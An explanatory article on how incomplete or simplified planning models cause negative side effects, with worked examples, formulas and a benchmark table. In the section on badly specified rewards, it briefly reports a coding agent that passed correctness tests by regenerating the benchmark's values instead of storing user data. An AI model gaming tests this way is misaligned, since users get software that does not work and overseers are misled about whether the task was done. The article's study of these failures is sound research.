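# Negative Side Effects from Incomplete or Simplified Planning Models

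## What is a planning model, and what does it leave out?

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with working out in advance what an agent should do, whether the agent is a robot, a self-driving car or a piece of software. A planning agent computes its actions from a description of its surroundings, called a planning model. The model lists the possible states of the agent's world, the actions the agent can take, and the outcomes and cost or reward of each action. A program called the planner then searches for the course of action that scores best on cost or reward.

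Every planning model leaves something out, either because the designer overlooked it or because including it would make the computation take too long. As a result, an agent can do its task well and still cause harm that its model could not represent. Researchers call such harm a negative side effect. How it comes about depends on what is missing and from which part of the model.

### Markov decision processes

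The most common kind of planning model is the Markov decision process (MDP). The survey *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, 1999) explains it with an office robot that fetches coffee, delivers mail and tidies a laboratory.

A state describes the robot's world at one moment, such as the robot being in the hallway with coffee while mail is waiting. An action is something the robot can do, such as moving to the next room or handing over the mail. The transition function $T(s,a,s')$ gives the probability that action $a$, taken in state $s$, leads to state $s'$. For example, the office robot might reach the next room 90% of the time it tries and stay put the other 10%. The reward function $R(s,a)$ assigns a number to each action in each state, positive for what the designer wants and negative for what the designer wants to minimize.

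A "Markov" model assumes that the present state contains everything relevant to what happens next, so how the agent got there makes no difference. Boutilier and colleagues point out that this is a property of the model, not of the system it describes. If some piece of history does matter, the modeller can include it in the state, though this increases the number of states. If the modeller leaves it out, the model's predictions will be inaccurate, and the error can't be detected from the model alone.

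A policy is a rule that gives an action for each state. Its value in a state is the total reward that the agent can expect if it starts there and follows the policy. For an agent that never stops acting this total could grow without limit, so modellers usually shrink each later reward by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 for every step of delay. The value of the best possible policy, written $V^*$, then satisfies the Bellman equation, which goes back to work by Richard Bellman in the 1950s:

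$$V^*(s)=\max_a\Big[R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\,V^*(s')\Big]$$

The sum is the average value of the states that action $a$ may lead to, weighted by their probabilities. The bracket adds the immediate reward, and the maximum picks the best action. Because $V^*$ appears on both sides, a planner can compute it by value iteration, which starts from arbitrary values and repeatedly applies the right-hand side to every state until the values settle. In each state, the best policy takes the action that attains the maximum. All the quantities in the equation come from the model, so a fact about the world that is not reflected in the model's states, probabilities or rewards cannot influence what the agent does.

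### Reaching a goal at least cost

Many tasks have an end point: a parcel arrives, a rescuer finds a victim. For these, planners use a version of the MDP with the name stochastic shortest path problem. Saisubramanian, Wray and colleagues (2018), in *Planning in Stochastic Environments with Goal Uncertainty*, define it by adding a start state and a set of goal states, and by replacing rewards with costs $C(s,a)$ that are positive everywhere except at a goal. A goal is absorbing, which means that the agent stays there once it has arrived. There is no discounting, and the planner minimises instead of maximising:

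$$V^*(s)=\min_a\Big[C(s,a)+\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\,V^*(s')\Big],\qquad V^*(\text{goal})=0$$

The equation gives sensible answers under two conditions, which *Risk-Aware Motion Planning and Control under Unknown Dynamics with Hybrid Observations* (2026) lists as standard. At least one policy must be proper, meaning that it reaches the goal with probability 1, and every improper policy must have infinite expected cost from at least one state. For example, a robot that shoves a box back and forth for ever incurs a cost for each shove, so the planner never prefers that to finishing. Under these conditions, at least one optimal policy always takes the same action in the same state. *On Solving a Stochastic Shortest-Path Markov Decision Process as Probabilistic Inference* (2021) uses this result to argue against the claim that an agent gains by randomising.

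In a goal-based model, costs stop accumulating when the agent reaches the goal. If the agent leaves a mess, the total reflects the cleanup only if the modeller included a penalty for the mess that applies before then. Boutilier and colleagues make the related criticism that a plan that counts as finished once the mail is delivered and the laboratory is tidy ignores a coffee request that arrives a minute later.

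### Features and action descriptions

Designers usually describe the states of a real problem by features, each of which is one variable, instead of listing the states one by one. The office robot's state has six features: its location (five values), the tidiness of the laboratory (five values), and four yes-or-no facts about mail and coffee. There are therefore 5 × 5 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 400 states, and a full table of transition probabilities for a single action would have 400 × 400 = 160,000 entries. But moving to the next room affects only the robot's location, and the other features evolve independently of it, so Boutilier and colleagues can describe that action with 66 numbers.

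Classical planning, the older tradition, simplifies further by leaving out probabilities and assuming a known starting state. It describes each action by its preconditions (what must hold before the agent can take it) and its effects (what the action changes). This style comes from STRIPS, a problem-solving program that Nilsson and Fikes (1970) presented in *STRIPS* as a new way to apply theorem proving. For example, "deliver coffee" has the preconditions that the robot is in the office and holds coffee. Its effects are that the robot no longer holds coffee and the request is no longer open.

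Any feature not listed in an action's effects keeps its old value. This convention saves the designer from stating everything that each action leaves unchanged, a difficulty known as the frame problem. But it also means that if the designer forgets that an action changes a feature, the model predicts with certainty that the feature stays the same. For example, if the model has a feature for whether the desk is clean, but the designer forgets that a full cup leaves a ring, the model predicts that a clean desk will stay clean when the cup is put on it.

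### The rug room

*Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) gives the standard example of the problem. A robot has to push a box from one place to another as quickly as possible. Its model includes everything that affects speed, but the designer overlooked the effect of pushing the box over a rug, so the robot dirties the rug.

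The rug room is a small numerical example of this. The floor has two rows of five squares, and a long bench separates the rows except at the two ends. The box starts at the left end of the lower row, and the goal is at the right end of the same row. The direct route takes 4 pushes, 2 of them over a rug. The only other route goes up, along the upper row and back down, which takes 6 pushes and avoids the rug. Each push costs 1 and always succeeds. The state is the square the box is on, so there are ten states, and no feature records the floor surface.

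The Bellman equation can be solved here by working back from the goal. The goal has value 0, the squares next to it have value 1, and so on. At the start, the robot compares 1 + 3 = 4 for the direct route with 1 + 5 = 6 for the detour, and goes straight over the rug. Modeling the robot's motion more accurately would not change its route. If each push failed one time in ten and left the box where it was, each square would take 1/0.9, or about 1.11, pushes on average. The two routes would take about 4.44 and 6.67 pushes, so the robot would still cross the rug, which is also the best policy in the real room for the task it was given.

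The model records neither the surface of each square nor whether the rug is clean. "Box delivered, rug clean" and "box delivered, rug filthy" are therefore the same state, with a value of 0. A designer who had thought of the rug could fix this particular room without a new feature by adding a penalty $p$ to each push over the two rug squares. The direct route would then cost 4 + 2$p$, and any penalty above 1 would make the robot go around the rug. But the fix fails once somebody moves the rug, because the penalty is attached to the squares and not to the rug. In the box-pushing experiments of Saisubramanian and colleagues, the agent has a feature for surface type, so a penalty it learns on one stretch of rug can carry over to another.

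### Why every model is incomplete

The designers left the rug out of the model by mistake. Designers check that a model includes what the assigned task needs. The floor surface does not affect the number of pushes, so no test of the robot's speed would have revealed that it was missing. Designers are therefore most likely to omit facts that do not affect the task, including many that people care about.

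Even a thorough designer cannot list every condition on which an action's success depends. The computer scientist John McCarthy called this the qualification problem and discussed it in *Circumscription* (1980). A full statement of when one can cross a river in a rowboat must require that the oars and rowlocks are present, unbroken and fit each other. The list can go on until the rule is almost impossible to apply, and someone will still think of a further condition. McCarthy also illustrated the problem with the puzzle of the missionaries and cannibals who must cross a river in a two-seat boat. A solver whom he calls an "inventive dunce" proposes walking to a bridge, since the puzzle does not rule one out. When the puzzle-setter bans bridges, he proposes a helicopter, and when he hears the official solution, he objects that the boat may leak or that a sea monster may swallow it.

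McCarthy considered using probabilities to handle unforeseen possibilities but rejected the idea, because people usually think of the ordinary crossing before a bridge or sea monster occurs to them, and so never list the possibilities to which probabilities would apply. An MDP has the same limitation, since its transition function assigns probabilities only to the next states that its designer listed. McCarthy instead proposed a rule for jumping to conclusions, which is to assume that nothing prevents the use of the boat except what follows from the known facts. He added that this works as a rule of inference in a puzzle, but that on a real river bank its result is only a hypothesis.

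An action's effects, like its preconditions, are hard to list completely, because each effect can have further effects. Moving a briefcase, for example, also moves its contents. The difficulty of specifying all these effects is called the ramification problem, and the dirt on the rug is a small example of it.

Designers also lack some facts because they don't know the places and people involved. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) describes a robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea that locked onto the hair of a woman asleep on the floor. The hazard was discovered only after the product was in use in Asia. A team in a country where people sleep in raised beds could test the robot for a long time without discovering it.

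Even if a designer knew everything important, the planner might still be unable to use it, because the number of states grows exponentially with the number of features. In the rug room there are ten states and four actions, a push in each direction. One round of value iteration takes, at worst, a number of steps equal to the square of the number of states times the number of actions, which here is 10 × 10 × 4 = 400. A careful designer might want to add ten yes-or-no features, such as whether the rug is clean, whether the wheels are wet, whether the door is open and whether someone is lying on the floor. Each one doubles the number of states, so the total rises to 10,240 and the worst case for one round to about 419 million steps. With ten more such features, there are about 10.5 million states and the worst case is about 440 trillion steps.

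Clever planners do much better than these figures on many problems, for instance by ignoring states that the agent cannot reach. Describing the problem by features also keeps the description short, as with the office robot's 66 numbers. But the worst-case planning time still grows exponentially with the number of features and actions, even in classical planning, which has no probabilities.

So designers simplify their models on purpose. Boutilier and colleagues observe that analysts in operations research often build models by hand that ignore features they judge irrelevant, or that summarize a wide class of states in a single new feature. In their 2018 paper, Saisubramanian and colleagues attribute the use of approximate methods that ignore chance altogether to the same exponential growth. *Minimizing the Negative Side Effects of Planning with Reduced Models* (2019) states that planning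 with the full model would always minimize the side effects of simplification, but requires too much computation. A designer who simplifies on purpose at least knows what was left out and can reconsider it, unlike one who never thought of the rug.

### Five kinds of omission

Omissions differ in where they sit in the model, and the harm differs accordingly.

Some models leave out possible outcomes of an action. The office robot has a 5% chance of spilling the coffee when it hands it over, but a model simplified to speed up planning may include only the successful delivery. The equivalent in the rug room would be a model in which every push moves the box straight, even though a push occasionally sends it sideways into the bench.

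Other models leave out differences between states. The full description may record which squares have rug on them, but the planner treats rug squares and bare squares as the same because a push has an action cost of 1 on both.

A third group of agents learn their behaviour in a simulator that lacks a feature of the real world. Designers build simulators too, as Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar note, so simulators have gaps for the same reasons as hand-written models. For example, a robot trained in a simulated room with only bare floorboards would learn a fast policy but have no experience of the rugs in the real room.

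Action descriptions can lack preconditions or effects. For example, the description of "push" may include the box's new position but omit the dirt the box drags along, or it may omit the precondition that the wheels must be dry.

Finally, a model leaves out things that nobody foresaw when building it, such as a new object or a familiar one that behaves in an unfamiliar way. Self-driving cars in Boston, instructed not to hit obstacles, stopped for seagulls that stood in the street and would not fly off. Engineers had not told the cars that edging forward can startle a bird, and added this only afterwards.

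## When does a gap in the model become a side effect?

Most gaps in a planning model do no harm. The model of the rug room has no feature for wall color, but this is harmless because pushing a box does not change it. Leaving the rug out of the model matters because the robot's pushes change the rug and its owner minds. A definition of side effects therefore has to refer to the real environment and the people in it, as well as to the model.

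### The definition

In their 2022 paper, Saisubramanian and colleagues consider an agent whose MDP contains everything it needs for its primary task. The agent's trajectory $\zeta=\{(s_1,a_1),\dots,(s_n,a_n)\}$ is the sequence of states it passes through and the actions it takes there. The researchers assume that a function $N(\zeta,E)$ gives the probability of a negative side effect when the agent follows $\zeta$ in environment $E$. In the rug room, $N$ is 1 for the direct route and 0 for the detour. If the owner takes up the rug, $N$ is 0 for both routes, although the robot's model and trajectory are the same. The designer can rarely work out $N$ in advance, but a user can estimate it by watching the agent.

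A separate penalty function, $R_{N,\theta}(\zeta,E)$, gives how much the side effect matters to a user with tolerance $\theta$. Two owners with identical rugs and robots have the same $N$, but one may care far less about dirt. The penalty and the primary reward may also have different units, such as the cost of cleaning a rug and the time taken to push a box.

The function covers whole trajectories because some harm comes from a combination of actions. For example, a robot may do no harm by leaving a box in front of one of a room's two doors, but blocking both traps anyone inside. Saisubramanian and colleagues call a side effect Markovian if it follows immediately from a single action in a single state. As with the Markov assumption in general, this can depend on what the state includes. Trapping someone by blocking the second door is a Markovian effect if the state includes the positions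 of all the boxes, but not if it leaves them out.

A side effect is avoidable if at least one policy completes the task with $N=0$ on every trajectory that the policy can produce. Otherwise it is unavoidable, as it would be if the rug covered the whole floor. A harm counts as unavoidable if every policy carries even a tiny risk of it, and as avoidable even if avoiding it takes a detour of a thousand pushes. Avoidable harm is therefore not always worth avoiding, and the paper acknowledges that an owner may prefer some dirt on the rug to a robot that takes ten times as long.

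The methods in the 2022 paper are for harms that are undesirable but not catastrophic, that always follow from certain actions in certain states, and that do not stop the agent from completing its task. If a harm is catastrophic, it is worth withdrawing the system to redesign it. Saisubramanian and colleagues' example, in their earlier overview, is a self-driving car that fails to detect a construction worker's hand signals. They conjecture that many side effects are less serious but still need attention, such as a car splashing pedestrians because it does not slow down for puddles.

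### What a planner needs in order to avoid a harm

The function $N$ does not refer to the agent's model. The condition that the model omits the effect comes from the verbal definition of side effects as "undesired, unmodeled effects" that occur in addition to the intended ones. The Bellman equation takes states, transition probabilities and rewards as inputs, and all three must account for a harm if the planner is to avoid it. The state must contain the feature that the harm changes, the transition model must include the harmful outcome, and the reward or cost must penalize it. The rug room illustrates what happens when only one of these is missing.

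Suppose first that the model lacks only a cost for a dirty rug. The state includes whether the rug is clean, and the transition model specifies that a push over the rug dirties it, but the only cost is 1 per push. The planner then predicts with certainty that the direct route will dirty the rug, and still chooses it because it costs 4 and the detour costs 6. Adding a cost for the dirty rug fixes this. If the last push costs an extra $p$ whenever the rug is dirty by then, the direct route costs 4 + $p$ and the robot takes the detour for any $p$ above 2. If the rug was dirty from the start, both routes incur the extra cost and the robot sensibly takes the direct one.

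Now suppose the designer has included the feature and a cost of 10 for a dirty rug, but has forgotten that pushing a box dirties the rug. The planner then predicts a clean rug and a total cost of 4 for the direct route, but the real cost is 14. Raising the cost of a dirty rug from 10 to 1,000 makes no difference, because the planner multiplies it by a probability of zero. The designer has to correct the description of the push action.

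A missing feature is harder to compensate for. Suppose the household washes the rug every tenth day for visitors, and muddy boots dirty it again by the next morning. The designer knows that pushing the box across a clean rug dirties it, at a cost of 10, and that crossing a dirty rug adds no cost. But the robot's state does not include whether the rug is clean, so the best the designer can do is add the average cost, 10 × 0.1 = 1, to every crossing. The direct route then costs 5 and the detour costs 6, so the robot goes straight every day, even when the visitors come. With the missing feature, and a sensor to set it, the robot would take the detour on that one day, and the average cost would fall from 5 to 4.2. Saisubramanian and colleagues propose this kind of averaging for a state that corresponds to several real situations with different severities, but it can leave the harm in place.

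The omissions described so far fit the same categories. Ignored outcomes and incomplete action descriptions are mostly gaps in the transition model, while merged states and features missing from a simulator are gaps in the state. Something nobody foresaw is usually missing from all three places. *Minimizing the Negative Side Effects of Planning with Reduced Models* covers the clearest case of a missing outcome. The full model contains the outcome, but the planner drops it to save time, so the agent may have to stop and replan in an unsafe place.

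### Task failure and bad luck

If the box jams against the bench and never arrives, the robot has failed at its task. The overview excludes system failures and harm from deliberate attacks on the system, but it allows for side effects that prevent the agent from finishing, which it describes as easier to identify. The boundary is therefore not perfectly sharp, but a designer who tests the robot on its task will find out about the jam but not about the rug.

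Bad luck is a separate case. Suppose the office robot's model includes the 5% chance of spilling the coffee at handover, and assigns a cost of 10 to a spill and 1 to fitting a lid. The expected cost of going without a lid is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, so the robot goes without and spills about one cup in twenty. The planner's calculation already included that risk. If the owner is unhappy with the result, the cost assigned to a spill was too low. The same spill is a negative side effect if the model contained only successful handovers, so one has to look at the model to tell which it was.

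A wrong probability is an intermediate case. If the model gives a spill a probability of 1% when it is really 5%, and a spill carries a penalty of 50, the planner computes an expected penalty of 0.5 instead of 2.5 and wrongly leaves off the lid. On a strict reading this isn't a side effect, because the model represents the spill, but the harm arises in much the same way and the transition model needs the same repair.

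### Is it only a badly specified reward?

Many researchers in AI safety trace side effects to the reward function alone. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, classify accidents by where the design went wrong, and attribute side effects to the wrong objective. In their example, a designer rewards a robot only for moving a box across a room, and the robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way. An objective that covers only one aspect of a large environment leaves the robot indifferent to the rest, so the harm would occur even with perfect learning and unlimited data. They put systems that have the correct objective but act badly because of poor training data or an "insufficiently expressive model" in a separate category. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) adds that there is often a true reward function that fully specifies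 the task in the environment where the agent will work. On this view, side effects occur because the designer wrote down a different reward function.

The planning account instead emphasizes that the agent's model cannot express the harm. Replacing one part of the model at a time tests the two views on the original rug room, which has ten states and a cost of 1 per push. If the robot had a perfect description of the states and outcomes but the same costs, it would still cross the rug, so Amodei and colleagues are right that the objective is wrong. If it had the owner's true wishes but the same ten states, it could not represent the wish for a clean rug unless the designer translated that wish into a penalty on particular squares. The rug room has both gaps, and closing one does not close the other.

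The same combination occurs in software engineering. Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, distinguish a requirement gap, between what people want and the requirements they wrote down, from a model gap, between the conditions assumed in testing and the real world. They describe a coding agent asked to speed up a key-value store, a program that keeps data and returns it on request. The agent achieved a sixfold speedup and passed every correctness test by regenerating the benchmark's predictable values instead of storing them. The requirements did not include storing the data users supply, and the test data did not resemble the arbitrary values of real users. They point out that more realistic data would not have added the missing requirement.

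A penalty can substitute for an outcome missing from the model, which supports the reward view against the planning account. Saisubramanian and colleagues (2022) use this remedy. They keep the agent's states, actions and transition model unchanged and add a second reward function for the penalties, which the agent learns from feedback. The state in their box-pushing experiments does not include whether the surface is dirty, so the penalty applies to pushing a box over a certain type of surface. This works because the harm always follows immediately from the action, so penalizing the action is as good as penalizing the result. It also depends on the state containing whatever triggers the harm. When they removed the surface type, the only feature left for predicting the penalty was whether the robot was pushing a box, and the agent became worse at avoiding the side effect.

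There is also a formal result on how far errors in the transition model amount to errors in the reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) compares a true transition model $T$ with an imperfect one $T'$, and calls the pair exploitable if they rank some two policies in opposite orders:

$$J_T(\pi)>J_T(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_{T'}(\pi')>J_{T'}(\pi)$$

Here $J$ is a policy's expected total discounted reward. The rug room with the forgotten outcome has this kind of reversal, since the detour is better in the true environment (6 against 14) but worse in the model (6 against 4). The paper proves that for every exploitable pair, there is a second reward function that reverses the ranking of the same two policies in the true environment. In the proof, this function rewards each action in each state according to how much more often $\pi'$ takes it than $\pi$ does. The converse is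 false. Two reward functions that reward different actions, regardless of state, can rank policies in opposite orders, but no change to the transition model could reverse the ranking, because the agent's total reward then depends only on which actions it takes.

This supports the reward view less than it may seem to. The construction reverses the order of one chosen pair of policies and guarantees nothing about the others, so it shows that the error can be redescribed as a wrong reward, but not that it can be repaired that way. Both transition models also share the same states, so the result does not apply when the model is missing a feature.

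Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, attack the idea of a single true reward more directly. In their example, an agent can press one of two switches, one leading to a safe end state and the other to an unsafe one, and its supervisor has mixed them up. Any reward function that the supervisor would accept as correct makes the agent press the unsafe switch. The example relies on the agent earning nothing in the end states, because it cannot act there, so the reward has to be for pressing a switch. A supervisor who could reward arrival in the safe state would get the right behavior despite the confusion. Their theorem is therefore narrower than it sounds, but it identifies a real weakness of penalties on actions. Such penalties depend on the designer's beliefs about outcomes and are wrong if those beliefs are wrong. The paper also notes that people may leave out of their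 instructions whatever they wrongly think is impossible, such as a robot jumping onto a table, so a gap in the designer's picture of the world becomes a gap in the reward.

In the 2021 *AI Magazine* version of their overview, Saisubramanian and colleagues argue that side effects can occur even when an agent pursues a legitimate objective that matches its user's goals. One of their examples is the Boston cars that stopped for seagulls. Passengers want the cars to avoid collisions, and the cars lacked only some knowledge about birds. They also argue that an unavoidable side effect need not mean the system's objective conflicts with the user's values. If every road to the destination has puddles, a user who knows about the splashing may accept it.

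Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) give the best reply in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*. They count an AI system as misaligned whenever the reward function it uses to choose its behavior differs from the true welfare of the people concerned. They compare a legitimate but incomplete objective to a contract to deliver peas for $200, which looks complete but doesn't specify what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop. Designers, like the parties to a contract, cannot think of every contingency, so misspecified rewards are, in their view, routine and largely unavoidable, and side effects are one form of this misspecification.

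This reply works against several of the overview's examples. The overview attributes the splashing of pedestrians to a model that did not account for how undesirable it is, but undesirability belongs in the reward function. The reply works less well against the seagull example, since the same objective with a correct transition model would have got the cars moving again. But those cars were stuck, which is closer to task failure than to a side effect. The rug room with a penalty on dirt and an outcome missing from the model is a cleaner counterexample, because the objective is right and the box arrives, yet the rug still gets dirty. The disagreement over puddles that a driver cannot avoid is largely about terminology. The reward function still omits something the user cares about, so Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield would have to call the car misaligned, even though it drives exactly as the user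 would choose.

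## What happens when a planner ignores unlikely outcomes?

The office robot's designer may know that it sometimes spills the coffee but leave the spill out of the planning model to speed up planning. When actions can have several outcomes, the planner has to work out what to do in every state the agent might reach. If each action has exactly one outcome, a plan is just a list of actions, which classical planners find quickly. Turning a model with chance outcomes into one without them is called determinization.

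### How determinization works

*FF-Replan* (Yoon, Fern and Givan, 2007) describes the planner that made the method popular. Before the agent acts, FF-Replan rewrites every action so that its outcome is certain. FF, a fast classical planner, then uses this simplified model to find a sequence of actions from the current state to the goal. The agent performs the actions one at a time and checks whether each leads to the state the plan predicted. If one doesn't, FF makes a new plan from the agent's actual state, using the same simplified model. This continues until the agent reaches the goal.

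Two common simplifications treat an action's outcome as certain. The most-likely-outcome version keeps only the outcome with the highest probability, so in the model, handing over the coffee always delivers it. The all-outcomes version turns each outcome into a separate action. The planner can then choose between "hand over and deliver" and "hand over and spill", as if the robot could decide which would happen. It chooses delivery, but the robot's actual handover still has the same risk of a spill.

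The most-likely-outcome version can remove every route to the goal from the model. In one travel problem that Yoon and colleagues tested, each leg of the journey ends with an action that usually fails, so the agent has to repeat it until it works. The most-likely-outcome version modeled only the failure and succeeded in none of 30 trials, while the all-outcomes version succeeded in all 30.

The all-outcomes version, by contrast, discards the probabilities, so the planner can rely on a one-in-a-thousand accident as readily as on a near certainty. Pineda and Zilberstein (2019), in *Probabilistic Planning with Reduced Models*, show the effect in a simulated car race. A car that chooses not to accelerate still has a small chance of speeding up in some direction, so a planner could build a whole plan from such accidents. The all-outcomes version needed more than twice as many moves as the best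 policy on all three tracks.

### The 2004 competition

In 2004, researchers held the first international competition for probabilistic planners. A server simulated each problem, and a planner had 15 minutes to attempt it 30 times. The organisers ranked planners by how many attempts reached the goal and how many actions the successful attempts took. Most entrants solved Markov decision processes (MDPs) and reasoned explicitly about probabilities. The winner was a version of FF-Replan that planned as if each action always had its most likely outcome.

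FF-Replan's win surprised the field, including the winners. Yoon and colleagues write of the method's "strawman nature" and say they hope their paper will lead to its "dethroning". FF-Replan was not an official entry in the next competition, in 2006, but when Yoon and colleagues ran its all-outcomes version on the competition's problems, it had a higher success rate than the official winner in eight of the nine domains.

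Their explanation is that most of the problems were forgiving. Fourteen of the twenty problems in 2004 involved stacking blocks or delivering boxes. At worst, a block fell on the table or a truck arrived in the wrong city, and the planner could recover from either by replanning. FF-Replan reached the goal in all 30 attempts on twelve of these fourteen problems. It did much worse where a mistake could not be undone. On a problem with exploding blocks, the two versions of FF-Replan succeeded in 3 and 5 of 30 attempts, although every other entrant failed every attempt. On a driving problem where only one of two routes had spare tires, both versions succeeded in 7 attempts, while one competitor succeeded in all 30.

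The scoring also did not account for side effects. Dropping a block only added the actions needed to pick it up again, and the scores would have been the same if the blocks had been fragile.

### A robot beside the road

*Minimizing the Negative Side Effects of Planning with Reduced Models* gives an example in which the ignored outcome is dangerous. A robot travels along a pavement next to a street, and its probability of sliding into the street is 0.1 per step at high speed and 0.02 at low speed. The most-likely-outcome model leaves out sliding at both speeds, so the planner chooses high speed to reach the goal sooner. It makes the same choice with the all-outcomes model, which lets it choose "go fast and stay on the pavement" as an action with a certain result.

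Over a trip of 10 steps, the chance of at least one slide is

$$1-0.9^{10}\approx 0.65 \text{ at high speed},\qquad 1-0.98^{10}\approx 0.18 \text{ at low speed}.$$

So the robot ends up in the street on about two trips in three, according to a plan in which this never happens.

Suppose a fast step costs 1 and has a 10% chance of a slide, a slow step costs 2 and has a 2% chance, and each slide adds 15. A planner with the full model calculates an expected cost of 1 + 0.1 × 15 = 2.5 for a fast step and 2 + 0.02 × 15 = 2.3 for a slow one, so it goes slowly. A planner using either determinization compares only 1 with 2, so it goes fast. Raising the cost of a slide doesn't change that choice, as with the forgotten dirt on the rug.

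Replanning doesn't solve this. After a slide, the robot's plan has no action for its new state, so the robot has to replan while it is in the street. Once it is back on the pavement, it uses the same model and goes fast again, no matter how many times it has slid.

The 2019 paper counts the replanning as the side effect, not the slide itself. Replanning in a state qualifies if a real action can lead to that state, the reduced model omits that outcome, and people consider the state unsafe for stopping to plan. In another of its examples, a self-driving car misses its turn and replans in the middle of an intersection. The definition is useful to designers, who can list such states in advance, but it is narrow. Under it, a robot with an escape plan ready would cause no side effect, even if it slid into the street on two of every three trips.

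### Dead ends

A dead end is a state from which the agent cannot reach the goal, so replanning there cannot help. Little and Thiébaux (2007), in *Probabilistic planning vs replanning*, used dead ends to separate the problems on which FF-Replan does well from "probabilistically interesting" problems, on which it should fail.

*Probabilistically interesting planning problems* (treszkai, 2018) summarizes in plain language the conditions for a planning problem to be probabilistically interesting. There must be more than one path to the goal, and the agent's choices must affect which path it takes. There must also be a dead end that the agent can avoid, though not trivially. This means that at some point on the way to the goal, the agent has two actions that could both still lead there, but one is more likely to end in the dead end.

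In the small "climber" problem, for example, someone is stuck on a roof because the ladder has fallen. They can shout for help, and a passer-by will certainly put the ladder back, or they can climb down without it and risk a fatal fall. Thiébaux and Little's problem file describes this risk as 50-50, but its code sets the chance of death at 0.4, which makes surviving the most likely outcome. The most-likely-outcome version therefore climbs down without the ladder. So does the all-outcomes version if it minimizes the number of actions, because climbing down takes fewer actions than waiting for the ladder.

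Little and Thiébaux also considered a version of all-outcomes determinization that uses the probabilities. It gives each outcome a cost of $-\log p$, where $p$ is its probability. Adding these costs amounts to multiplying the probabilities, so the plan with the lowest total cost is the one most likely to go exactly as intended. The risky climb costs $-\ln 0.6\approx 0.51$ and the certain rescue costs 0, so the planner chooses to shout for help. The same rule would make the robot on the pavement go slowly, since its chance of a trip with no slides is 82% at low speed and 35% at high speed. But the rule doesn't account for how long the trip takes or how bad a slide is, so the robot would go just as slowly beside an empty lawn.

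If the sliding robot can always get back onto the pavement, its problem has no dead end and so doesn't meet Little and Thiébaux's conditions. Their classification covers problems in which ignoring chance stops the agent from reaching its goal. Many side effects don't keep the agent from its goal, so a problem can be uninteresting in their sense and still be dangerous for people nearby.

### Choosing which outcome to keep

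The triangle tireworld is the best-known probabilistically interesting problem. A car has to cross a triangular road network and may get a flat tire on each move. Only some locations have a spare, and a car with a flat and no spare can't move, so it has reached a dead end. The shortest route has few spares, but a longer one has a spare at every stop. If the chance of a flat is 40% and the car passes through five places without spares, its chance of getting through is $0.6^5$, or about 8%.

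Pineda and Zilberstein (2014), in *Planning Under Uncertainty Using Reduced Models*, tested models that kept only one outcome of each move, on ten networks of increasing size. When the model kept the more likely outcome, no flat tire, the car reached the goal in 60 of 100 simulations on the smallest network, 15 on the next, then 4, then 2, and none on the larger ones. When the model kept the less likely outcome, a flat tire on every move, the car reached the goal in all 100 simulations on every network.

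If a planner assumes that every move causes a flat tire, it has to choose the route with spares everywhere, because the car can't reach the goal any other way. That route is also the safest in reality. *Generalizing the Role of Determinization in Probabilistic Planning* (Pineda and Zilberstein, 2017) points out that this assumption gives the optimal policy for networks of any size. A problem can therefore meet Little and Thiébaux's conditions and still have a determinization that solves it perfectly. The weakness of the method is that someone has to choose the right determinization.

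Assuming the worst outcome does not always work. Pineda and Zilberstein note that it would work badly in the car race. It would also keep the sliding robot at home, since in the worst case the robot slides at either speed. Choosing the most likely outcome can be a matter of luck. In the 2008 competition's version of the tireworld, a flat tire has a probability of exactly 0.5, so the outcome the planner assumes depends on how it breaks the tie. FF-Replan happened to assume a flat tire and succeeded every time.

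Pineda and Zilberstein therefore search for a good determinization automatically. Their program tries every possible one on the smallest version of a problem, simulates the resulting behavior, and keeps those with the highest chance of reaching the goal. It then picks the one with the lowest expected cost and uses it on the larger versions. Searching and solving the small problem together took at most about two minutes. For the tireworld, the program assumed a flat tire. For the travel problem, it assumed that every action succeeds, even one that works only once in 25 attempts, because failure there only wastes time.

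The search is limited by what it measures, so it would learn to avoid slides into the street only if they stopped the robot from arriving or if the simulator penalized them. If a slide added one step to the robot's trip, the search could settle on the model without slides, which would be the right choice for the task.

### Allowing for a few surprises

Some problems have no good determinization. On the exploding blocks problems from the 2008 competition, the best one that Pineda and Zilberstein found had any success on only 3 of 10. They had already proposed a more general method in 2014 that keeps some of the uncertainty. For each action, the designer labels some outcomes as primary and the rest as exceptions. The planner always considers the primary outcomes but allows for at most $k$ exceptions in any one run.

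To do this, they add a counter $j$ to the state, which gives the number of exceptions the plan still allows for. If an outcome has probability $p$ in the full model, and the primary outcomes of that action have a total probability of $P$, its probability in the reduced model is:

$$T'=\begin{cases}p & \text{if } j>0 \text{ and the outcome is primary } (j \text{ stays the same})\\ p & \text{if } j>0 \text{ and it is an exception } (j \text{ falls by 1})\\ p/P & \text{if } j=0 \text{ and it is primary}\\ 0 & \text{if } j=0 \text{ and it is an exception}\end{cases}$$

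The designer chooses $k$ and the maximum number of primary outcomes per action, $l$. The most-likely-outcome version of FF-Replan is the special case with $l=1$ and $k=0$. Larger values bring the model closer to the full one and increase the number of states the planner must consider.

Pineda and Zilberstein's 2019 paper tests these models on a race track with 34,897 states and three finishing points. Each attempt to change the car's speed has a 10% chance of failing completely and a 5% chance of going slightly wrong. The cost is the number of moves to the finish. The figures below are ranges over the three finishing points.

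| Primary outcomes ($l$) | Exceptions ($k$) | Extra cost compared with the best policy | Planning time compared with the full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 19–35% | under 0.02% |
| 2 | 0 | 14–29% | 0.02–0.12% |
| 1 | 1 | 2–4% | 0.3–1.8% |
| 1 | 2 | 1–2% | 7–25% |
| 1 | 3 | under 1% | 48–119% |

Planning for a single exception removed most of the extra cost and still took less than a fiftieth of the time the full model needed. With three exceptions, the reduced model saved little time, and for one finishing point it took longer than the full model. Adding a second primary outcome helped less than adding an exception, and for one finishing point it made the result slightly worse. According to the 2017 paper, it is possible to construct problems where more exceptions lead to worse plans.

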